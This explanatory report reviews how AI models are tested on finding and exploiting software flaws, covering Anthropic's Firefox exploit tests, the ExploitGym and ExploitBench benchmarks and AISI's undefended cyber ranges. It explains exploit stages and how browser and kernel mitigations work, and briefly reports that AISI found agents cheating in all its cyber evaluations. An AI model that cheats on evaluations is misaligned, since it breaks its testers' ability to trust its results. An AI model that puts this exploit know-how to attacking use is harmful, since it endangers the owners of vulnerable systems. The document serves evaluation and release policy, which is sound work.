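# Testing AI vulnerability research under reduced-security conditions: what the results predict and how they should inform release

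## What reduced-security testing is and why it is disputed

AI developers, universities and government institutes test how well large language models can find software flaws and turn them into attacks. Many of these tests are easier than a real attack. The target program may lack some of its usual protections, nobody may be guarding the network, or the developer may have switched off the filters that normally stop the model from helping an attacker. A reduced-security condition is any test setting that removes a protection the real world would have. Researchers disagree about how far such results carry over to real attacks. Their disagreement matters because developers have cited exploit tests when deciding who may use a model.

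### The Firefox test of March 2026

In March 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let someone break its security rules. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of the 22 as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in all of 2025. These were real flaws in the current version of the browser, and Mozilla's next release fixed most of the issues Anthropic had reported.

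Anthropic then gave the model a harder task. It supplied the flaws it had submitted to Mozilla and told the model to write an exploit, a working program that turns a vulnerability into actual harm. To pass, the exploit had to read one file on the target machine and write another, which the target program is supposed to prevent. Anthropic ran the test several hundred times, spent about $4,000, and got a working exploit in two cases. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the companion post by Anthropic's researchers, puts the number of runs at around 350, which means a success rate well under one per cent and a cost of roughly $11 a run.

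Both exploits worked only in Anthropic's test environment, which ran a stripped-down version of Firefox's JavaScript engine, the component that runs the code in web pages, on its own and without the browser's sandbox. A sandbox confines a program so that an attacker who takes it over still can't reach the rest of the computer. Anthropic called the exploits "crude" and acknowledged that Firefox's layered defences would have stopped them. It added that flaws that let attackers escape a sandbox are sometimes found, and that an exploit like Claude's is a necessary part of a complete attack.

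Anthropic concluded that the people who patch software had the advantage for the moment, because the model was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, and finding them cost an order of magnitude less. But Anthropic doubted that this gap would last. Ben Asher and colleagues took the model's two successes as an early warning, because five other Claude models had failed the same test outright. A month later Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, produced 181 working exploits on the same test, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026).

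Sources disagree about what the test measured. Anthropic's main post describes it as an attempt to find the upper limits of the model's ability, while Ben Asher and colleagues write that it measured the capability floor. Both descriptions are defensible, because the missing sandbox and the hundreds of tries raised the result, while the small sum spent on each try lowered it. A reader who wants to use the number has to account for both effects, and knowing what the work consists of helps with that.

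### From a flaw to an attack

Vulnerability research begins with finding a flaw. Security researchers call a flaw a zero-day if the software's maintainers don't know about it, and an N-day once someone has disclosed or patched it. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that N-days cause a large share of real harm, because many devices stay unpatched for some time and the patch itself shows attackers where the flaw was. A test that gives the model a known flaw skips the search, but that doesn't make it artificial, because many attackers also start with known flaws.

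The next step is to trigger the flaw by producing an input that makes the program misbehave, usually by crashing. Researchers call such an input a proof of concept. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that a proof of concept shows the flaw is real and reachable, but leaves open whether an attacker could use the flaw to do harm. Most earlier benchmarks stopped at this step.

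Building an exploit means turning the crash into control. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, split this work into a ladder of 16 capabilities in five tiers, using known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine inside Chrome. The model must

1. reach the faulty code;
2. trigger the flaw;
3. gain limited control over memory inside the engine's own sandbox;
4. extend that control beyond the sandbox;
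5. redirect the program and run code of the attacker's choosing.

A pass/fail score doesn't show how far up this ladder a model gets. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) uses the same ladder and separately counts the runs that get past the engine's sandbox, because several publicly available models reach the tier below but struggle to go further.

An attacker often needs more than one exploit. Carlini and colleagues give the example of an operating system that randomises where its code and data sit in memory. An attacker who can use one flaw to write to memory doesn't know where to write, and needs a different flaw that reveals the layout. Combining flaws in this way is called chaining. Attacks on modern browsers generally require it, because an attacker who controls the JavaScript engine is still confined to the browser's sandbox.

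Intruders also have to operate inside a network, moving from machine to machine towards something valuable. For a long time testers had no good measure of this and relied on capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) moved beyond these challenges because they were too simple and unrealistic, and represented defensive monitoring poorly. AISI instead built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising or testing attacks. One range, described in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours.

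The Firefox exploits of March 2026 belong to the exploit-building stage. The model had no sandbox to escape and no network to cross.

### What a test can relax

The most familiar way to relax a test is to switch off the target's mitigations, which are protections built into software or an operating system that make a flaw harder to exploit, such as sandboxes and randomised memory addresses. A system with its protections switched on and well configured is a hardened target. Switching mitigations off raises the score because the model doesn't have to defeat them.

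A test can also leave out defenders. A target is defended if people or tools watch it and respond to attacks under way. This is separate from being hardened, since a laptop with every protection enabled may have nobody watching it, and a badly configured company network may have a security team on call. Leaving defenders out raises the score because the model can succeed with clumsy or noisy attacks that defenders might have stopped. AISI acknowledges this about its own ranges, which had no active defenders or defensive tooling and no penalty for setting off alerts.

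Testers may also remove the model's safeguards, which include the refusals it learned in training and the filters around it that block harmful requests. Removing them raises the score above what a member of the public could get from the same model. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that testing with the developers' filters off does not reflect how the public gets these models. It is closer to trusted access, a programme that gives vetted users a version with fewer safeguards. The model can still refuse some requests when the filters are off. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) ran their main experiments in *ExploitGym*, a benchmark of 898 real vulnerabilities, without the filters and still recorded 36 refusals from OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

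Giving the model help also raises its score, because it removes work an attacker might have to do. Testers can supply a known flaw, an input that triggers it, the source code, or a way into the network. Some kinds of help are more realistic than others. Anyone can download Firefox's source code, and AISI gave its agents open internet access because a capable human attacker would have it. A foothold inside a company network helps the model more, since an attacker might first have to break in.

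Other conditions lower the score. Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, time and computing budget. A test that uses too little of it understates what a patient attacker could get. Wang and colleagues allowed two hours per task. When they extended this to six hours for two models, Claude Opus 4.6 levelled off within the first 30 minutes, at about 15 exploits, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well past two hours. A short limit therefore hides more of a strong model's ability than a weak one's, and makes the gap between them look smaller than it is. AISI saw something similar on its ranges, where Mythos Preview was still improving at the cap of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes).

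More effort does not always help, though. Lee and Brumley prompted models mid-task to keep going or to consolidate what they had. With these prompts, the number of flaws GPT-5.5 used to gain control inside the engine rose from 13 to 22. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the number fell from 16 to 8, partly because technical errors ended more of its runs.

These conditions vary independently, as a comparison of four tests makes clear. None of the four had a defender.

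| Test | Target's protections | Help given | Limits on effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox exploits (Ben Asher and colleagues) | Sandbox and some others removed | Known flaws, crashing inputs, hints, an automatic checker | About 350 runs, $4,000 in total |
| ExploitBench (Lee and Brumley) | V8's deployed mitigations on | Known flaw, its patch, source code | 300 turns per run, three runs |
| ExploitGym, main runs (Wang and colleagues) | Switchable mitigations off | Known flaw, triggering input, source code; patch withheld | Two hours, one attempt |
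| 32-step range (AISI) | Weakly protected network | Network access, explicit direction to attack | 100 million tokens, ten attempts |

ExploitBench keeps the target's mitigations in place but gives the model the patch, while ExploitGym's main runs withhold the patch and drop the mitigations. Usually some test conditions raise the score while others lower it, and nobody has measured the net effect. Neither benchmark can therefore be called simply the easier test, and a score from a relaxed test does not necessarily overstate the model's ability.

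### Why testers relax conditions

The best reason to give up some realism is that models can score zero on a fully realistic test for years and then suddenly start to succeed. Cheng and colleagues write that the strongest models of February 2026 could barely develop exploits even with most defences disabled. Those models and their much weaker predecessors would very likely have failed every time against a complete, hardened browser, so the developer would have seen no difference between them. Removing the sandbox revealed a difference, and in that sense the Firefox result was a warning.

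Relaxed conditions also let testers isolate one skill. A model that fails to break into a hardened program may have failed to understand the flaw, been stopped by a mitigation, or refused to try. Wang and colleagues removed the filters so that blocked requests would not be mistaken for lack of ability, and made mitigations switchable so that they could measure how each setting affects the success rate.

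Some relaxations also keep the test from hurting anyone. A researcher can't responsibly have a model attack a working hospital network to test it against the staff on duty. An attack on a simulated network has no real victims, as long as the agents stay inside it. Carlini and colleagues searched for flaws inside containers cut off from the internet, and demonstrated some of their exploits on flaws that maintainers had patched more than a year earlier.

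Lee and Brumley object that disabling a deployed mitigation changes the capability being measured. Exploiting V8 without its sandbox is a different task from exploiting the V8 that people use, they argue, and success at the first may not scale down to success at the second. This is a good reason not to read a reduced-security score as a discounted real-world score. It is a weaker objection to using the score as an early warning, which only requires that models tend to gain the easier ability first. But the warning becomes less useful as models improve, and AISI expects that ranges without defences will soon be too easy to tell the most capable models apart. It plans hardened and defended ranges with active monitoring and real-time response to incidents.

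### The questions in dispute

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with the model than with the best tools otherwise available. Predicting it from a reduced-security test requires external validity, meaning that the result holds outside the test, and a comparison with what attackers can already do. The Firefox test compared Claude only with other Claude models. Ben Asher and colleagues nonetheless concluded that motivated attackers working with language models will write exploits faster than ever before. That may well be true, but two successes against an unsandboxed engine don't establish it. AISI was more cautious, saying after Mythos Preview completed the 32-step range that it could not be sure the model would succeed against well-defended systems. A month later, as quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, it still listed performance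 against defended enterprise systems among the questions its evidence leaves open. This uncertainty about defended systems is little reassurance to an organisation whose network resembles the undefended range.

It is an open question how much such results should count when a developer decides whether to release a model. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would have to consider further safeguards if future models broke through the exploitation barrier. By April it had restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners, and Cheng and colleagues name the model's ability to develop exploits as one of the main reasons. The evidence for that ability included the relaxed Firefox test, but Carlini and colleagues also reported exploits against fully hardened systems. The decision is harder when a model succeeds only under relaxed conditions. Withholding it guards against an ability that may be months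 away, but it also denies defenders a skill they can use now to work out which flaws are dangerous enough to patch first.

The remaining question is who should decide. Anthropic designed the Firefox exploit test, ran it, interpreted it, and controls the release of the model. Outside benchmarks reduce this control only somewhat. Anthropic itself ran the Claude models on ExploitBench and gave the transcripts to Lee and Brumley to verify. It also ran Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym. AISI can test with the filters off because developers treat it as a trusted partner. Wang and colleagues, who include researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, wrote that settling the appropriate guardrails would take discussion among many parties, and left that discussion outside their paper.

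## Exploit tests with the target's defences switched off

Most of the evidence on how well models write exploits comes from Anthropic's Firefox test, ExploitGym and ExploitBench. They leave different amounts of the target's protection in place, so comparing their results gives some idea of how much the missing defences matter. Other differences between the tests also affect the scores.

### What the main mitigations do

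Address randomisation (ASLR) hides where a program's code and data sit in memory, so an attacker needs a leak, a way to make the program reveal an address. If testers turn randomisation off, the addresses stay the same from run to run, and the model can look them up on its own copy of the program. The test then no longer measures whether the model can find a leak and combine it with the original flaw. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has its own version of this defence, which changes the kernel's location at each start-up.

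A stack canary protects a function's return address, the location where the program continues after the function finishes. The compiler places a secret value beside this address. An attacker who writes past the end of a buffer to change the address will usually overwrite the secret too, and the program then detects the change and stops. A test without canaries can't show whether the model could learn the secret or get around it. How much this matters depends on the flaw, because canaries guard only this part of memory and many flaws corrupt memory elsewhere.

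The V8 heap sandbox works inside the JavaScript engine and, despite the similar name, protects something different from the browser's process sandbox. Wang and colleagues explain that it replaces raw memory addresses with entries in a restricted table, so an attacker who corrupts one of a web page's objects can't use it to reach arbitrary addresses. With the heap sandbox off, a model that can corrupt a single object is close to controlling the whole engine, and the test no longer shows whether the model could have escaped the heap sandbox.

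The process sandbox, which the Firefox test lacked, surrounds the engine. Cheng and colleagues compare taking over the engine completely to taking control of an entire tab. The attacker still needs another exploit to reach the rest of the computer. Without the process sandbox, the model can use the computer's files as soon as it runs its own code in the engine, so the test doesn't show whether the model could find that other exploit and chain it with the first.

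### The Firefox 147 test

The 181 exploits that Claude Mythos Preview produced in April 2026 came from a more formal version of Anthropic's March Firefox test. The model's system card, which sets out its abilities and risks, describes the test. The model received crashes in 50 categories, all found by Claude Opus 4.6 in Firefox 147 and since patched. As in March, it attacked the browser's JavaScript engine without the process sandbox and had to read one file and write another.

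Anthropic ran five trials per crash category, or 250 per model, and told the model which category to start from in each trial. The model could then look at the other crashes and pick a different one, so choosing a promising flaw was part of the task. A trial earned half marks for partial control of the engine and full marks for executing code.

Anthropic gives the success rates in charts, which *Firefox 147*, an independent summary of the card, transcribes as follows.

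| Model | Full code execution | Full or partial control | Full code execution, two bugs removed | Full or partial control, two bugs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 0% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | 15.2% | about 0% | 7.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 84.0% | 4.4% | 85.2% |

The main figures for Mythos Preview match the counts in *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), a blog post that reports 181 working exploits and 29 more runs with partial control. Out of 250 trials, the working exploits make up 72.4%, and the two groups together (210 runs) make up 84.0%. The figures for the version with two bugs removed come only from the transcription.

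Almost every successful trial had relied on the same two bugs, whichever category the model started from, so Anthropic repeated the test without them. Mythos Preview's rate of full code execution fell from 72.4% to 4.4%. The 72.4% is therefore closer to a measure of how reliably the model recognised the two most exploitable bugs and exploited one of them, not the share of Firefox bugs it could exploit. Across both versions of the test, Mythos Preview used four distinct bugs to run code, while Opus 4.6 used one, and did so unreliably.

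Which rate matters depends on the attacker. Someone with a stock of unpatched flaws needs only one good one, so a model that finds the best of them is very useful. The 4.4% rate is the relevant one for an attacker who has a single unpromising flaw. Even that rate is an advance on Opus 4.6, which produced no full exploits without the two bugs. The stricter version therefore still supports Anthropic's early warning, but the size of the jump depends heavily on those two bugs.

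Oddly, Sonnet 4.6 did better after Anthropic removed the two easiest bugs. From a few transcripts, Anthropic suggests that the model could recognise these bugs as the best candidates but couldn't finish an exploit for either. Without them, it explored the other crashes more thoroughly and got further. If that explanation is right, making a test easier can sometimes lower a weaker model's score, so its score on an easier test isn't necessarily an upper limit on its score on a harder one.

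None of these figures shows what would have happened with the process sandbox in place. The card reports that, in a separate test by an external partner, Mythos Preview failed to find any new exploit in a properly configured, fully patched sandbox. That sandbox wasn't Firefox's, so the result only suggests that Firefox's would have stopped many of the exploits.

The test has since become too easy for the newest models, which leaves almost no room to measure the next one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 produced full exploits in 245 of 250 trials (98.0%), compared with 221 for Claude Mythos 5 and 131 for Claude Opus 5. The test still ran without the process sandbox. Anthropic did not report a version without the two easiest bugs, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement since April lies in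 exploiting difficult flaws.

In another test in the same card, Anthropic gave its models about 830 entry points into fully patched open-source programs and asked them to find a flaw themselves and exploit it. Mythos 5.1 took control of the program's execution, which earns the top grade, on 17 targets. Much of its Firefox score evidently depends on starting with known crashes, and on two of the underlying flaws being very well suited to exploitation.

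### How ExploitGym checks an exploit

ExploitGym covers a much wider range of software. Of the 898 patched flaws that Wang and colleagues collected, 520 are in ordinary programs, such as the video tool FFmpeg and the encryption library OpenSSL, 185 are in V8 and 193 are in the Linux kernel. In the main runs, the defences are off and the model has two hours per task as an agent that can run commands and write programs.

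The agent attacks a separate target machine that holds a flag, a piece of text newly generated for that target. The first stage of the check tests whether the agent submits the correct text. The agent can't read the flag with its starting permissions, so a correct submission proves that it ran code it should not have been able to run.

In the second stage, another AI agent reads the record of the attempt and decides whether the exploit used the flaw named in the task. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, 157 of them through the intended flaw, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210, 120 of them through the intended flaw. In most of the other cases, the agent had come across a more useful flaw close to the one it was studying. Wang and colleagues count only exploits of the intended flaw as successes, which makes models easier to compare and helps defenders judge how dangerous a particular bug is.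 But an attacker can use any flaw, so the published success count understates how often the agents broke in.

Human experts checked 58 of the judging agents' verdicts. The judge running on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts every time. The judge running on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56 and wrongly credited the tested agent with using the intended flaw in the other two. Both judges scored most of the models, and people settled any disagreements between the judges. Only the Claude judge scored Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, so the counts for those two models may be slightly too high.

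Mythos Preview's 157 successes on 898 tasks also do not give its success rate on exploitable flaws, because Wang and colleagues do not have a known working exploit for every flaw, and some may not be exploitable. Some failures also came from models giving up. Claude Opus 4.7 solved only 7 tasks, fewer than the older Opus 4.6, and often stopped early after deciding that the flaw was not exploitable.

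With OpenAI's content filters back on, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits.

### What happened when the defences came back on

Wang and colleagues reran the tasks each model had solved in the main runs with the standard defences on. These were address randomisation and stack canaries for ordinary programs, address randomisation and the heap sandbox for V8, and kernel address randomisation and a limit on user namespaces for the kernel. User namespaces are a Linux feature that gives ordinary programs access to more of the kernel's code, and so gives attackers more to target.

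The table shows each model's successes before and after. The totals and percentages are calculated from Wang and colleagues' counts for each kind of software.

| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 | 6% |
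| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 15 → 0 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 12 → 0 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 0 | 0% |

The average survival rate across the seven models in this table is a poor predictor of how most of them perform with the defences on. Together they had 369 successes with the defences off and 69 with them on, so about 19% survived. Applying that 19% to each model's score with the defences off predicts 29 surviving exploits for Mythos Preview, which had 45; 10 for GPT-5.4, which had 3; and 7 for the four weakest models together, which had none. The prediction is close only for GPT-5.5.

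A separate rate for each model wouldn't solve the problem, because the share of exploits that survive also depends on the software. Mythos Preview kept 45% of its V8 exploits but only 23% of those against ordinary programs. GPT-5.5 did worst on V8, where it kept 3 of 27, and best on the kernel, where it kept 8 of 22. Some of these counts are very small, and GPT-5.4's perfect survival rate on the kernel comes from a single exploit. Even so, a survival rate measured on one model and one kind of software can't be applied to others.

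Turning the defences on also widened the gaps between models. Mythos Preview solved 1.3 times as many tasks as GPT-5.5 with the defences off and just over twice as many with them on. GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.4 grew from about twice as many tasks to seven times as many. Tests with the defences off can therefore understate the strongest models' lead over the rest on a hardened target.

With the defences off, GPT-5.4 built one of its V8 exploits from a five-line input that tripped an internal check in a developers' version of the engine but caused only a harmless error in the normal version. When Wang and colleagues restored the defences, GPT-5.4 could no longer run code. Its analysis of the flaw was good enough, but its exploit needed addresses that randomisation hides and access to memory that the sandbox blocks.

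### What the re-run leaves uncertain

Wang and colleagues re-ran only the tasks that a model had already solved, so the 45 for Mythos Preview is the number of tasks it solved in both conditions. Its score on all 898 with the defences on from the start is unknown, but 45 is a low estimate because the model had only one attempt at each task. On another attempt, it might have solved some of the tasks it failed, and a few of those solutions might have worked against the defences too.

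The way the tasks were chosen also exaggerates the effect of the defences. A model that solves a task once may fail the next time by chance, and re-running only the solved tasks counts those failures but leaves out tasks the model failed at first and might solve on a second try. ExploitBench gives a rough idea of how large this effect could be. Lee and Brumley ran Mythos Preview three times on each bug and found that, where it ever managed to run code, it typically did so in two of the three runs. If ExploitGym's tasks are similar, up to a third of the 157 exploits might have disappeared on a second attempt even with the defences still off. That would leave about 105, so chance alone can't explain the fall to 45, but the defences probably account for less of the fall than the table suggests. Repeating the solved tasks with the defences still off would have shown how much of the fall was due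 to chance, but Wang and colleagues report no such repeat.

ExploitGym can toggle each defence separately, but the published comparison switched them all on together, so it doesn't show whether address randomisation, canaries or the heap sandbox accounted for most of the effect. A company that has deployed only some of these protections can't use the table to estimate its own risk.

Even with defences on, the tests don't cover a complete system. For V8, the target is a small program that runs the engine on its own, and the listed switches don't include the browser's process sandbox. Wang and colleagues mention that sandbox among the protections they restored in the GPT-5.4 case, which seems to conflict with the rest of their description. Either way, the 20 V8 exploits that still worked with defences on take over the engine, and they are not known to work against a full copy of Chrome.

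Despite these problems, the score with the defences off helps predict the score with them on. The models with the most successes with the defences off also had the most with them on, both overall and within each kind of software. All three models with more than 50 successes in the main runs had at least one exploit survive, and none of the models with 15 or fewer did. A developer could reasonably treat a rise from 15 to 54 as a sign that its next model will start to defeat mitigations. However, the pattern rests on seven models, and the design of the re-run helps produce it, because a model can't keep more exploits than it started with.

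### ExploitBench keeps the engine's defences on

Lee and Brumley avoided the conversion problem by testing against V8 as Google ships it, with the heap sandbox, address randomisation and canaries active. Their 41 bugs date from 2024 or later, and each qualifies for a $10,000 bounty that Google offers to the first researcher with a working exploit. They tested nine models. A program checks the 16 steps and credits a step only if the exploit works three times, with the memory arranged differently each time.

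In the main set of runs, without coaching or a developer's own tools, Mythos Preview ran its own code by exploiting 18 of the 41 bugs. None of the eight publicly available models did so on any bug. GPT-5.5 came closest, gaining control of the program's execution on one bug, and it completed that exploit when Lee and Brumley let it use Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Coaching helped Mythos Preview on some bugs and hurt it on others. It succeeded on 16 with coaching, and Cheng and colleagues count 21 on which it succeeded in at least one of the two sets of runs.

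Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each gained limited control inside the heap sandbox on at least a dozen bugs. Among the public models, only GPT-5.5 got beyond the sandbox, on two bugs. Lee and Brumley argue that a larger budget would have made little difference, because the stalled runs generally had not used up their 300 turns. Mythos Preview, which did get through, usually gained useful control inside the engine by about turn 40 and finished its exploits between turns 110 and 200, so it spent most of its turns on the later part of the task, which includes escaping the sandbox.

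This supports Lee and Brumley's objection that disabling a deployed defence changes the capability being measured. The heap sandbox is the main obstacle on which today's models differ. In a V8 test without it, a model that can corrupt memory only inside the sandbox may appear able to write a complete exploit. ExploitGym's figures are consistent with this: GPT-5.4 produced 15 V8 exploits without the defences and none with them. The easier test can still serve as an early warning, because it separates public models that all scored zero on ExploitBench's final step in the main runs.

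Two tests can also give very different results when both keep V8's defences on. Mythos Preview managed to run code using 18 of ExploitBench's 41 bugs (44%), but only 17 of ExploitGym's 185 V8 bugs with the defences restored (9%). Several differences between the tests favour a higher score on ExploitBench. It supplies the patch, counts the best of three runs and uses bugs that qualify for an exploit bounty, while ExploitGym allows one attempt and includes crashes that may not be exploitable. Lee and Brumley also criticise ExploitGym's two-hour limit, because some models get through about eight times as many turns as others in that time.

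ExploitBench is easier than a real attack in some respects. Lee and Brumley acknowledge that many of the patches they supply come with a test that already triggers the flaw. The engine also runs outside the full browser, so a model can reach the top of the ladder without having to get past Chrome's process sandbox. A model with a perfect score could therefore still fail to take over a computer.

Lee and Brumley also don't test whether the model can turn its exploit into a usable payload that evades security software and stays on the machine, or whether the exploit works when the attacker is unsure which browser version the victim has. They warn against reading their scores as a rate of successful attacks. In one respect, though, their test is stricter than an attacker would be, since an exploit that works only one time in three earns no credit even though it might still be worth using against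 many victims.

### GPT-6 Astra and the problem of familiar bugs

In May 2026, Lee and Brumley took the gap between Mythos Preview and the public models as a sign of what public models would soon be able to do. Less than four months later, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI's figure for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 78.5%, according to the security company Penligent.

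A percentage on this benchmark can measure different things. Anthropic reports both the share of graded steps a model completes and the number of runs that end in full code execution. Mythos 5.1 completed an average of 11.8 of the 16 steps in runs without coaching. It produced a full exploit in 222 of 410 runs (54%), counting those with and without coaching. OpenAI describes Astra's result simply as a perfect score. That 100% is comparable to Mythos 5.1's 54% only if both companies counted the same thing.

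OpenAI also doubted its own result because of contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the test material in training. The ExploitBench bugs are public, and so are accounts of how to exploit some of them. Lee and Brumley had considered this risk, and their randomised checks prevent a model from earning credit by copying memory addresses from a published exploit. They found 429 submissions with fixed addresses, none of which earned credit. But a model that remembers the general method can still rebuild the exploit, and Lee and Brumley don't claim to have ruled out memorisation.

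The risk grows as a benchmark ages. Anthropic's researchers published a detailed account of one Firefox exploit in March 2026, and Lee and Brumley released their code and the public models' transcripts in May. Mythos 5.1's training data runs to June, so it could include both publications, though nobody has shown that either raised a later score.

OpenAI responded by building a new set of 20 high-severity V8 bugs, disclosed between June and August 2026. It reports that Astra exploited these bugs to run code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, while producing much less text. Astra also found two zero-days and used them in an exploit. OpenAI says it is reporting both zero-days to the maintainers. These results apply to Astra with Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's trusted access programme, not to the version most customers get.

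noze's *GPT-6 Astra* puts the score on the newer bugs at 39.0%. This is a secondary source, so the exact figure deserves some caution. If it is right, the fall from 100% is large, and contamination is an obvious explanation. It isn't the only one. The newer bugs may be harder, the two percentages may count different things, and with 20 bugs a few difficult ones can move the result a long way. Comparing how the same two models do on old and new bugs, with the same scoring, would help to separate these causes.

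noze also gives Astra 42.4% on ExploitGym. Mythos Preview's 157 successes come to 17% of the original 898 tasks, so this looks like a large advance, but the two figures may not be comparable. The version of ExploitGym in Anthropic's September card has 869 tasks, and Anthropic reports results for both two-hour and six-hour limits. It also lets each model judge its own exploits. Without knowing the time limit, the judge and whether the defences were on, a reader can't say how much of the rise from 17% to 42.4% comes from the model.

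Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that ExploitBench and ExploitGym revealed a gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 that older benchmarks had hidden because models were already scoring near the maximum. The public version of ExploitBench can now hide differences between the highest-scoring models for the same reason. OpenAI also relied on expert-led tests against a hardened browser and operating system to judge Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model failed to solve most medium and hard challenges on real software without planted flaws.

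## Simulated networks with no one defending them

Cyber ranges measure what an intruder can do inside a network after compromising the first machine, which exploit tests leave out. The ranges AISI used in spring 2026 had weak protections and no defenders. In December, AISI published results from a network with much stronger protections but still no security team.

### How a cyber range works

A range consists of virtual machines, which are complete simulated computers running on a few real servers. In his 2025 talk on AISI's designs, Ghanem contrasted this with capture-the-flag challenges, where a few Linux containers can usually all connect to one another and a player can quickly map the whole system. AISI wanted Windows machines, firewalls between parts of the network, and clues in one place that only become useful in another. An attacker there has to explore, hit dead ends and return to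 earlier findings.

AISI's ranges assume that the attacker has just gained access to the network, Ghanem said. He added that AISI had cut back its studies of phishing because it considered that risk already well evidenced. A success rate on a range therefore applies only once the attacker is inside. If an attacker got into one company in ten, and the model then completed the attack in three in ten of those networks, the whole operation would succeed three times in a hundred.

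Once inside, the model works as an agent that runs a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. In the standard setup described in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the agent has Kali Linux (a version of Linux that comes with security-testing tools), some additional cyber tools and a budget of up to 100 million tokens. A model can't hold that much text in its working memory, so the software around it condenses earlier parts of the run as it goes.

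Testers score a run by how far the agent got along a route the designers planned. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the ranges as networks whose vulnerabilities experts have arranged into a sequence. The sequence lets testers give partial credit, which a capture-the-flag puzzle does not. But the score doesn't show why a run stalled. As AISI points out, the model may have lacked the security skill for the next step or been unable to sustain a long plan.

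Reaching the goal doesn't always prove skill, because an agent can get there by cheating. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so testers also have to read the record of what the agent did.

### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. The agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. Doing so takes 32 steps, which AISI groups into nine milestones. The steps include exploring the network, exploiting flaws, stealing credentials and reverse-engineering programs.

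On 30 March 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security authority, wrote that no public model had completed the scenario, according to teiss' *chaos or control*. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and AISI soon reported that it had completed the scenario in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

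Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, but most of its lead over Opus 4.6 came from the three complete runs. Those runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 total steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly further than Opus 4.6 usually got.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview. The newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. AISI said that its estimate of the best models' capabilities can change noticeably with a later version of one model, so a result obtained before release may be out of date by the time the public gets the model.

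One success is enough to show that a model can complete the range, but ten runs give only a rough estimate of how often it will. If each run has the same chance of success, independently of the others, 3 successes in 10 give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for that chance, using the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) method. At the lower limit, three or more successes in ten would occur only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper limit, three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. For 6 successes in 10, the interval is about 26% to 88%.

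The two intervals overlap a great deal. If the two checkpoints were equally good and nine of their twenty runs succeeded, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes over a third of the time. The doubling from April to May is therefore weak evidence of improvement by itself. The newer checkpoint also completed AISI's other range, which the earlier one had failed to complete, and this makes a real improvement more likely.

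AISI also gave the models different numbers of runs and different token limits. Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. Several earlier models had only five runs at that length, and AISI stopped the oldest ones at 10 million tokens. A chart of progress on The Last Ones is therefore more reliable for the newest models, although the older ones were so far behind that this probably changes little.

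An attacker may also care more about succeeding eventually than about the success rate of a single run. At a 30% success rate per run, five independent attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. At 7%, they give about 30%. According to AISI, a run of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85, so retrying is cheap on a network where nobody notices the failures. On a watched network, the first failure might alert the defenders and make later attempts less likely to succeed, in which case this calculation no longer holds.

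#### How long a person would take

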